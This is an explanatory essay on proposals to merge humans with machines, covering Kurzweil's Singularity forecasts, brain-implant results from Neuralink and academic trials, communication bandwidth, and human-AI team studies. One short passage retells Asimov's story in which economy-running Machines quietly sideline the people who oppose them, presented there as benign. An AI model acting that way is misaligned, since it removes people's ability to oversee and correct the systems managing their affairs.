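# Merging humans with machines, and machines that manage or imitate people: the arguments for and against

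## What does merging with machines mean, and who proposed it?

Merging with machines is the proposal that people should connect themselves to computers so closely that some of their thinking or acting depends on the machine. Some supporters want abilities that no unaided brain has. Others expect AI to overtake people and see merging as the way to avoid becoming bystanders. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made roughly this case in his 2017 essay "The Merge".

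The proposal is part of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human mind, body and lifespan. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker traces the modern movement to the Extropians, a circle of futurists around Max More, who co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose declaration listed ageing, suffering and the limits of human and artificial intellect among the conditions people might redesign.

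A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands, stimulates the brain, or does both. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all areas of thought. Transhumanists who favour merging usually hope that BCIs will let people share in superintelligence instead of merely living alongside it.

### Degrees of coupling

People use the word "merge" for very different arrangements, and an argument that works for a phone may fail for an implant.

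The loosest form of merging is to carry a device and rely on it. A review in Nautilus, *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), gives the example of driving directions, which people don't need to memorise because their phones supply them. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher whose forecasts dominate this subject, sees the phone as a slow version of what he wants. In an interview with Science Friday, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he looked forward to thoughts that appear in the brain without any typing.

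An implant that reads the brain couples a person to a machine more closely. Electrodes pick up the activity of neurons, and software translates it into commands, such as moving a cursor. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes the best-known example. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company's wireless chips let people with paralysis from spinal cord injuries control computers by thought. Information flows from the brain to the machine, which carries out an intention the person has formed.

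An implant that stimulates the brain changes what the brain does, instead of only responding to its signals. A deep-brain stimulator, for example, eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease by sending electrical pulses through thin electrodes into regions involved in movement. Some implants also record brain activity and adjust their pulses in response.

Replacing brain tissue with electronics would go further, because the person would lose the original part and depend on the substitute. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's whole brain, bit by bit, with a computer simulation. The furthest step is uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a whole mind from a brain to a computer.

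Phones and both kinds of implant exist, but nobody knows how to perform Moravec's operation or upload a mind. Nearly all the evidence for judging the arguments comes from the existing devices, while the hardest puzzles about identity come from the hypothetical procedures.

### From symbiosis to the Singularity

The idea began with a modest proposal in Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, hoped that brains and computers would soon form a partnership as close as that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect depends on the tree for food.

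Licklider's evidence was a diary he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he then understood at a glance, and hours more converting other researchers' measurements into a comparable form. He admitted that one man observing himself made a poor sample, but he used the diary to propose a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the clerical work in between, fast enough to take part in the thinking as it happened. He listed what was still missing as shared computers, better memory, better programming languages and better equipment for input and output. None of these required surgery, so his symbiosis is closer to using a phone than to having an implant.

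He also thought the symbiosis would be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the brain in most of its functions one day. He cited an Air Force study group that expected machines to do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. He qualified his rule that people set the goals with the phrase "at least in the early years".

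In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". If humans contribute less at each step, their partnership with machines may not last long.

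In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the popular name "the Singularity" to the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science fiction writer, and stories in that genre had featured brains linked to computers since at least 1962. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to reach it, including merging with machines: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, biologists could improve the human brain, or the interface between person and computer could become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman.

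Vinge grouped the work on networks and interfaces under the name intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought IA would probably be much easier than AI because it starts from a mind that already works, whereas a builder of AI has to work out what a mind is and then make one. Most of the projects he proposed were mundane, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. But he also considered direct links to the brain and estimated how much information they could carry. Even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, if surgeons could place a huge number of electrodes very precisely. He thought adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones would be far harder, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the hardware.

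He had hoped to find that IA was clearly the safer approach, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and that they would keep the competitive instincts that humans evolved, which a machine built from scratch might lack.

### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil turned these ideas into a timetable. He also changed the meaning of the word: for Vinge the Singularity was the arrival of superhuman intelligence by whatever route, and for Kurzweil it is the merger itself. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) set the date at 2045, and Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), keeps to it. The forecast has three steps:

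- By 2029 AI reaches human level. Kurzweil's criterion is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who question it by text cannot tell it from a person.
- In the 2030s people connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain he credits with abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The nonbiological part of the mind then has thousands of times the capacity of the biological part.
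- By 2045 the link has expanded human intelligence "many millions-fold".

This cloud link is hard to place among the degrees of coupling. The brain stays whole, as with an implant, but almost all of the thinking would happen outside it, as after an upload.

The dates rest on one trend, which Kurzweil calls the "law of accelerating returns." He argues that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His main evidence is a graph of how many computations per second a dollar could buy from 1939 to 2023, adjusted for inflation. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps mean equal multiplications. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the 2024 book as it had in 2005, or a doubling every sixteen months.

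AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from the earlier book how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 should buy 10¹⁷ computations per second. If the world by then spends $10¹² a year on computing, each year's purchases add 10²⁶ computations per second, which is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 should buy 10²⁶ computations per second. At the same level of spending, a year's purchases would then add 10³⁵, a billion times the human total, and Kurzweil judged that this would be disruptive enough to call the Singularity.

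The choice of 2045 looks more like a judgement than a calculated result. The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶, takes about thirty doublings in some fifteen years, or one every six months. At the sixteen-month pace, the same period allows only eleven doublings, a factor of roughly 2,400. The 2024 forecast is for a smaller rise, from thousands to millions between the 2030s and 2045, which the slower pace could roughly achieve. Separately, AI Impacts finds it unclear why the turning point should come at a billion times human capacity and not in the early 2030s, when machines first match it.

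Kurzweil expects the trend to last. He accepts that every technology runs into limits, but he thinks a new one will take over each time, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Becker answers that nothing guarantees a successor will arrive on schedule, and he cites economists who found that keeping chips on their doubling course took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. On AI, though, Kurzweil has fared better than his critics. He notes that experts surveyed in 2018 expected human-level machines around 2060, and that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to his own date of 2029. Becker's doubt that existing kinds of computer could run such an AI looks much weaker after the progress of 2025 and 2026.

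The part of the forecast that concerns the brain is doubtful. Linden (2011), in *The Singularity is Far*, accepted the exponential trend in computers and scanners, and he agreed with Kurzweil that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system. But Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with understanding them. Geneticists can sequence genomes ever faster, yet nobody could work out from the finished human genome how an egg becomes a baby. In his view, insight into the brain grows linearly however fast the data accumulate. Kurzweil, answering a similar criticism in a letter to the magazine *Commentary*, pointed to the yearly doubling in the quantity and precision of information about the brain, but this doesn't answer Linden's objection, because it concerns data rather than understanding.

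Kurzweil has long wanted to put hardware in the brain without surgery by sending in nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, through the capillaries. He once expected them by the late 2020s. Linden pointed out that such a robot, at seven microns across, would be about half as wide as the body of a typical neuron and would have to push through the minuscule gaps between cells, which hold strands of protein and sugar that carry signals. It would also need a power supply and a way to escape the immune cells that engulf foreign bodies, all without disturbing the activity it was meant to measure. Linden called these problems enormous, though not insoluble in principle.

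Cheaper computing does little for any of this, because researchers may not experiment on patients the way engineers test faulty chips, which they can destroy and replace. According to Becker, Kurzweil said in 2024 that safety concerns had put brain-computer interfaces behind his schedule, and suggested that simulated brains might soon replace living ones in tests. Becker replies that building such a simulation would require the detailed brain scans that the new devices were meant to provide. He adds that the resolution of non-invasive scans of living people was hardly better in 2024 than in 2000.

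In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up that wants to deliver nanoparticles to the brain through the nose and control them from a cap with magnetic coils. This is much less ambitious than building robots that find their own way, but Oreskovic reports that the company is still experimenting on mice, that the cap it showed was a mock-up, and that a product is years away, if one ever comes.

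### Three separate claims

Writers on merging humans with machines often treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. For example, a patient's success in moving a cursor by thought has no bearing on whether software should run a ministry.

The most literal claim about merging is that coupling humans with machines eventually makes it impossible to say where the person ends. Kurzweil relies on this claim when he argues that people are not in competition with AI. He reasons that if AI becomes part of us, its achievements are ours. Whether that follows depends on what makes something part of a mind, what makes someone the same person over time, and who is acting when a device helps.

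Another claim is that machines could manage human affairs, which would require no implants. Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" is a classic version of this idea. In the story, huge "Machines" direct the world economy in 2052 and have grown too complex for any human to check. When some people try to thwart them, the Machines quietly sideline those people without harming anyone, and the story's expert on robots concludes that humanity is in good hands.

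The remaining claim is that machines could imitate particular people well enough to replace them in some roles. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his late father's letters, music and bills. He expects an AI to use them, along with DNA and the memories of people who knew his father, to build a program that he can talk to. He grants that philosophers may deny that the program is his father, but argues that it would be more like his father than his father would be, had he lived.

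## What can brain implants do today?

Paralysis usually spares the part of the brain that controls movement. When someone with a spinal injury tries to move a hand, neurons in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends signals to the muscles, still fire much as they did before the injury. Most implants that let people operate computers rely on this activity, so they detect attempts to move a hand or mouth rather than thoughts in general.

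### From neurons to a cursor or a word

The best-documented system belongs to a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He is paralysed, and few people can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speaking. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the system.

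The system samples the voltage at each of its 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. A neuron that fires produces a brief spike, so the software filters out slower fluctuations. Every 20 milliseconds, it computes two numbers for each electrode, 512 in total. The first is how many times the voltage crossed a threshold, which roughly tracks the number of spikes nearby. The second is the power of the signal in the range of frequencies where spikes occur.

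A decoder, which is a statistical model trained on examples, then has to learn which patterns of numbers go with which intentions. A paralysed person cannot demonstrate the movement they have in mind, so researchers choose the movement in advance. Neuralink described the usual method for a cursor in a 2021 post. The computer moves the cursor to a series of targets while the person imagines moving it by hand, and the decoder learns to match the neural activity to the cursor's movement. For speech, the person tries to say sentences shown on a screen.

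Once trained, one decoder continuously estimates the cursor speed and direction the person intends, and another detects clicks. The man in Card's study controls his cursor by imagining moving his right hand, even though his electrodes are in the speech area. On a new day he needs less than a minute of practice to regain control.

The speech decoder works with phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. Every 80 milliseconds it estimates the probability of silence and of each of the 39 phonemes of American English. These estimates are too noisy to convert directly into words, so a language model uses patterns in which words tend to follow one another to search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely sentence. When the man stops, a larger language model compares the best candidates, and the wait for the final text is typically just under two seconds. A synthetic voice modelled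 on his own from before the illness can then read it aloud.

The language model removes many errors, but it makes the remaining ones harder to notice. The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* describes a system that shows this clearly because it relies on much weaker signals, recorded from outside the skull while healthy volunteers type. Adding a language model cut the share of wrong words from 55 to 39 per cent but raised the share of wrong characters from 28 to 31 per cent. Where the signal was poor, the model produced a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. When one volunteer typed a sentence that began "cars are not allowed", the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs". Implants supply better signals, so less guesswork is needed, but a listener still cannot tell a fluent mistake from what the speaker meant. The problem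 grows when AI drafts whole replies.

### How researchers measure a cursor's speed

Laboratories usually test cursors on a grid of squares. One square lights up, the person selects it, and another lights up. The score is a rate in bits per second:

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking one square from a large grid conveys more bits than picking one from a small grid. The formula uses N − 1 because it treats the grid as a keyboard with one key reserved for "delete". It subtracts wrong selections because each would take one press of that key to undo.

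On a 14 by 14 grid, for example, N is 196, and log₂(195) is about 7.61. Someone who makes 26 correct selections and three wrong ones in a minute has 23 net selections, or 0.383 a second. Multiplying 7.61 by 0.383 gives 2.92 bits per second, very close to the average of 2.90 that the man in Card's study achieved on a grid of this size.

The result depends on the grid. On a 6-by-6 grid with larger squares, the same man scored 1.67 with his implant and 2.59 with an eye tracker, a camera that follows his gaze and needs no surgery. On the finer grid he scored only 0.80 with the eye tracker, because gaze is too imprecise for small squares. In daily life he uses the eye tracker for the large buttons in the implant's own menus and the neural cursor for the small targets on his personal computer.

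### Neuralink's trials

Card's participant has wires running through his skull to a cart of computers, and his carers need about twenty minutes each day to set up the equipment. Neuralink's implant is much more convenient because it sits in the skull and sends its data wirelessly. It records through flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the cortex.

Neuralink's brain implant is still experimental. The company first put one into a person in January 2024 and announced two years later that it had 21 participants. By November 2026 it reported more than 30. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company that month to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device.

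The first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost much of his control about a month after the operation. He told Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip* that Neuralink found 85 per cent of his implant's threads had moved out of position. The company did not disclose this until May 2024, months after it had found the problem. It then changed its methods, and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's announcements. Neuralink also reports no serious adverse event linked to the device.

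Speeds have risen quickly. Arbaugh's record stood at 4.61 bits per second in March 2024, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. By Neuralink's figures, an able-bodied person with a mouse averages 8 to 10. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers, with each movement standing for a letter. Academic researchers tested a similar method with a full keyboard in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026). The faster of two participants reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group involved in the work. Neuralink's reported typing speed is higher, but it comes without an error rate.

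Brain signals drift over days, partly because electrodes shift, so decoders lose accuracy and users have to recalibrate them. Recalibration took Neuralink's participants about 55 minutes a week, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). In October 2026 Neuralink announced that it had used more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to reduce the need for recalibration. It trained new models on the recordings without labelling what the person had been trying to do, so that the models would learn which patterns stay stable despite the drift. Some participants went from calibrating for ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. In one experiment a decoder still worked about twenty months after its last calibration.

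The company also moved a model from one participant to another. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that engineers left 99 per cent of the model unchanged and that it still beat the second person's existing decoder. If this works in more people, new users could start with most of the training already done.

With the new models, one participant set a company record of 11.32 bits per second, which Neuralink describes as better than most able-bodied people. The figure comes from the company's own technical report, and Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods. On a 14 by 14 grid, it would mean about three net selections every two seconds. That is remarkable for someone who cannot use their hands, but only slightly faster than other people already are with a mouse. Musk wants much higher rates because he thinks slow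 communication with computers will leave people behind.

### Speech

Speech is faster than pointing, and decoders for it have improved a great deal in three years. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, but their decoder got about one word in four wrong when using a large vocabulary. A year later Card's team reported in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* 97.5 per cent accuracy with a vocabulary of the same size, sustained for more than eight months.

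The 2026 study followed the man whose implant appears above as he used it at home. Over 19 months he used the system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute, compared with about six a minute on the head-controlled mouse he had before. He also kept a full-time job.

Accuracy at home was lower than in tests. When he read sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right. In ordinary conversation, he marked 53 per cent of his sentences as entirely correct at the first attempt, corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. These figures slightly understate the decoder's accuracy, because he judged strictly and often ran several sentences together, so one wrong word could stop a long passage from counting as entirely correct. A larger limitation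 is that the evidence comes from one man, and Card and colleagues say they do not know how far the result will apply to other people, illnesses or places in the brain.

Neuralink began its own speech trial more recently. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a Russian news report, says one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with an error rate of 5.8 per cent. The company is aiming for 140 words a minute, the pace of conversation.

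All of these systems rely on the user physically trying to speak, which is tiring for someone with ALS. Imagining the words would be easier. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied imagined speech in four people who already had electrodes in the motor cortex. Imagined words produced the same patterns of activity as attempted ones, but weaker. Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words wrong. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate rose to between 26 and 54 per cent.

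Because attempted and imagined speech overlap, an implant can to some extent pick up words that its user never meant to say. Kunz and colleagues asked two participants to count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised imagined speech better than chance. This is partly why some legislators want special protection for neural data.

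But when the researchers asked people to think more freely, for example about a favourite quotation from a film, the output was mostly gibberish. They also found two ways to reduce leaks. One was to train the decoder to treat imagined speech as silence, which worked on recorded data. The other was a lock that opened only when the user imagined a chosen keyword. In live tests with one participant, the lock responded correctly 98.75 per cent of the time.

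In October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer speak. When he imagines saying the keyword "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, takes over his computer and carries it out. Tesla Mag reports that Neuralink presented this as a first example of what a faster connection would make possible. The engineers also linked his implant to his phone so he could call his wife and talk to her in a synthetic voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only this participant has tried the prototypes, and that Neuralink has not published how quickly or reliably they work.

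The Grok prototype makes only a limited connection between a brain and an AI, although it looks like a merger of the two. The implant sends a sentence to the computer at the speed of dictation, and Grok does the rest with abilities it already had. A healthy person can get the same help by talking to a phone. But for someone who can neither speak nor move, imagining one sentence instead of making dozens of cursor movements could save a lot of effort.

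### Other routes to a faster connection

Paradromics, a company in Texas, has published much higher data rates than anyone else. Its *Clinical Study* puts the Connexus implant at more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and at more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company says these rates are ten to twenty times those shown in Neuralink's trials and the academic BrainGate trials.

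The comparison is misleading because the Paradromics test used sheep. Researchers played the animals sequences of tones and measured how well software could identify them from activity in the auditory cortex. This shows how much information the electrodes can pick up about a sound the researchers chose. A grid test measures how fast a person can choose and act, and a better electrode cannot make that faster than the person can decide.

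The tests in sheep do provide good evidence of durability, however. In October 2026 Paradromics reported that recordings from two of the sheep had stayed stable for more than four years and that the electrodes had not moved, which matters because some of Arbaugh's threads had shifted. The company has also begun a trial in people, and its first participant is a woman in Michigan who has difficulty speaking.

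Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, hopes to avoid placing electrodes in brain tissue. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $252 million in a seed round, a start-up's first major funding. OpenAI was one of the investors and said it would also work with the company on AI models for its research.

Merge Labs plans to combine ultrasound with specially designed molecules. Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain, where it can detect changes in blood flow or, when focused on one spot, alter the activity of neurons. But the skull weakens and distorts the waves, and blood flow responds to neural activity only after a second or more, so the reading is slow and indirect. Merge Labs wants to use molecules instead of electrodes to make contact with neurons, which might give a more direct signal than blood flow. The molecules would have to reach the right cells and stay there without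 doing harm. This approach would therefore replace some of the risks of surgery with risks closer to those of a drug or a gene therapy. Subsense, the start-up that Kurzweil advises, is taking a similar approach, and both companies depend on research that has a long way to go.

### Putting signals into the brain

The signals discussed so far leave the brain. A merger of the kind Kurzweil describes would also need to send information into the brain, where the achievements are older and more limited. The most successful device is the cochlear implant, which converts sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the nerve running from the ear to the brain. More than a million people have received one. It works well partly because the brain does most of the interpreting, and users often need months to learn to understand speech through it.

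Stimulating the cortex can produce a sense of touch. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh worked with a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. They connected sensors in the robot's hand to electrodes in the part of his brain that registers touch, so he felt a sensation in his own hand when the robot gripped something. He no longer had to judge by eye whether he had a grip, and his median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

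Artificial vision is cruder. A pulse in the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light, and researchers try to combine these spots into shapes. Also in 2021, Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported on a blind woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She could recognise some letters and the edges of objects. This is far less information than the million bits per second Vinge imagined sending through the optic nerve. Neuralink is developing a visual implant called Blindsight, and in 2024 the FDA granted it a status that speeds up review. According to Tesla Mag's summary, last updated at the end of October 2026, the company had still not announced a date for a trial in people.

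### Memory, knowledge and intelligence

Research on memory has come closest to producing an implant that improves thinking. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. The researchers recorded the firing patterns when a patient stored an image successfully. They then stimulated the hippocampus with a pattern modelled on the patient's own, and performance on the memory tests improved by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have made up for a deficit. It also only helped patients store images they were looking at.

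There is no good evidence that an implant has given a healthy person new knowledge, better reasoning or higher general intelligence, partly because hardly anyone has looked. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, so the trials by Neuralink, BrainGate and Paradromics accept only people with severe disabilities, and they measure whether those people can communicate or control a device.

The other reason is scientific, and it would remain even if healthy volunteers came forward. Researchers can train a decoder for movement because they know what the person is trying to do at each moment. To write a fact into someone's memory, they would need to know how that particular brain stores facts, and which of its billions of neurons to stimulate in what order. Linden's objection to Kurzweil, that collecting data about the brain is not the same as understanding it, applies here. The 50,000 hours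 of recordings have made cursors steadier, but they come from the motor cortex, and nobody knows how to use them to teach someone French.

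## Would a faster link to computers let people keep up with AI?

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink partly because he thinks people communicate with computers too slowly to keep up with AI. He set out the argument in a long interview in 2024, published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. It has three premises:

1. People send information to computers very slowly.
2. This slowness limits what they can do with AI.
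3. A direct link to the brain would remove the limit.

If all three premises are true, a good enough implant would let people work alongside machines that would otherwise outpace them. There is good evidence for the first and much less for the other two.

### How fast do people communicate?

Musk estimated that a person's average output over a whole day is less than one bit per second. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (the fragments of words that language models work with) in that time. He was wrong to treat a token as one bit, because most carry more, but his conclusion holds for most people. If an English word carries about five bits, someone would have to speak or type more than 17,000 words in a day to average one bit per second. But this average includes sleep and silence, so it mostly shows how little of the day people spend communicating.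 Musk's argument depends on how fast people can communicate when they try.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, put that speed at about 10 bits per second. They asked how many different outcomes a person could have chosen between in a given time, ignoring variation that made no difference to the task.

Their main example is an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, so each letter carries only about one bit. The typist therefore conveys about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

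Slow fingers could explain this result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they act on it. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. One record holder memorised the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Another champion memorised the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second.

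The figure of 10 bits per second is a round number for a wide range. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 bits per second, for memorising strings of ones and zeros, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects, with reading English at 28 to 45. Even the highest of these is tiny compared with what the senses take in. A single cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. Only about one bit in every hundred million affects what the person does.

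Some neuroscientists think the estimate leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei of Case Western Reserve University told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a trip. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter here because people instruct an AI consciously.

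### Does slow communication hold people back?

Musk said that an AI that communicates at terabits per second would get bored talking to a person, because it would be like "talking to a tree". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says his brainchip patients will soon outperform a pro gamer* quotes him as saying that slow human output would "diminish the link between humans and computers".

The serious worry is that a job that needs a person's input will either wait for it or go ahead without it. Boredom isn't the real problem, because software can do other work while it waits for an answer.

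How much a faster link would help depends on how much of the job's time goes to communication. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take, so the remaining parts limit how fast the whole job can be done. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967.

Suppose a task takes 100 hours. A person still does ten hours of it, five thinking and five communicating, and AI does the other 90 hours of work a hundred times faster, in 0.9 hours. The task now takes 10.9 hours, which is about nine times faster. The table shows the effect of changing something else as well.

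| Change | Hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 9 times |
| AI becomes ten times faster again | 10.1 | 10 times |
| Communication becomes ten times faster | 6.4 | 16 times |
| Communication becomes instant | 5.9 | 17 times |
| Communication and AI both become instant | 5.0 | 20 times |
| The person does one hour of the task instead of ten | 2.0 | 50 times |

Musk is partly right on these numbers. Once AI is fast, making it even faster barely speeds up the task, while a better link nearly doubles the task's speed. But a link ten times faster provides most of that gain, and the megabits per second that Musk hopes for would add very little. As long as the person needs five hours to think, the task can't run more than 20 times faster.

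The result depends heavily on the assumption that the person splits their time evenly between thinking and communicating. An instant link would make the task run 53 times faster if they spent nine of the ten hours communicating, and ten times faster if they spent only one. People with paralysis are often closer to the first case. The man in Card's study managed about six words a minute before he used his implant, so communication was the slow part for him.

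A healthy typist spends much of the time at the keyboard deciding what to write, so it's hard to separate that from the typing itself. Musk conceded something similar in the interview when he said that condensing an idea into a few words may help people find what matters in it, and that faster communication would probably be "far more verbose".

The last row of the table shows a bigger gain, which a person can get without an implant by handing over more of the work to an AI. A request of 20 words contains roughly 100 bits, yet it can set an AI working for hours, because the AI already has most of the knowledge it needs. Jiang (2026) makes the same point about conversation in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. A short sentence can convey a great deal because both speakers share a language and a situation.

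Musk also suggested that people might remain useful to AI as a "source of will", giving machines purposes to carry out. If so, people have even less need for a fast link, since it takes few bits to state a purpose. It would be harder to check whether the machine had done what they wanted, but that is mostly reading and thinking, so sending information to the computer faster would help little. People would also be doing less of the work themselves, so it seems odd to call this keeping up with AI.

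### How well do people and AI work together?

The calculation assumes that the person's ten hours are worth having. Experiments on human-AI teams test whether people actually improve the result.

Chess offers the longest record of people teaming up with computers. Vinge proposed in 1993 that such teams should enter tournaments. The world champion Garry Kasparov tried it in 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, in a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player had a chess program to help him. According to Kasparov's essay "The Chess Master and the Computer" (2010), he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match with them ended 3–3 because the programs cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

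In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They beat grandmasters who also had computers, and Kasparov credited the win to their skill in directing the programs. The result did much to spread the idea that a person with a machine beats a machine alone.

The advantage faded as the programs improved. In correspondence chess, players may consult programs and have days to think about each move, and at the highest level nearly every game is now a draw. That is partly because chess between near-perfect players probably ends in a draw, but it still leaves a person little chance to improve on the program. A faster link wouldn't help players who already have days to type in a move.

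The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the tests were scored differently, the paper compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

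On average, the teams of people and AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (an effect size of 0.23). One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

The averages combine tasks with very different results, which depend on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Working together raised the result by 0.46 over people alone on tasks where people were better, but lowered it by 0.54 compared with the AI alone where the AI was better.

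Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI alone 73 per cent, but the two together were right 69 per cent of the time, less than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

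Performance fell when teams had to choose from a fixed set of options, but seemed to improve when they created something open-ended, such as text or an image. The gain of 0.19 came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Telling people how confident the AI was, or giving them its explanation, made no significant difference.

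These findings count against Musk's second premise. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, which takes very little information to send. The losses came from people judging poorly when to trust the AI, and a faster link would not improve that judgement.

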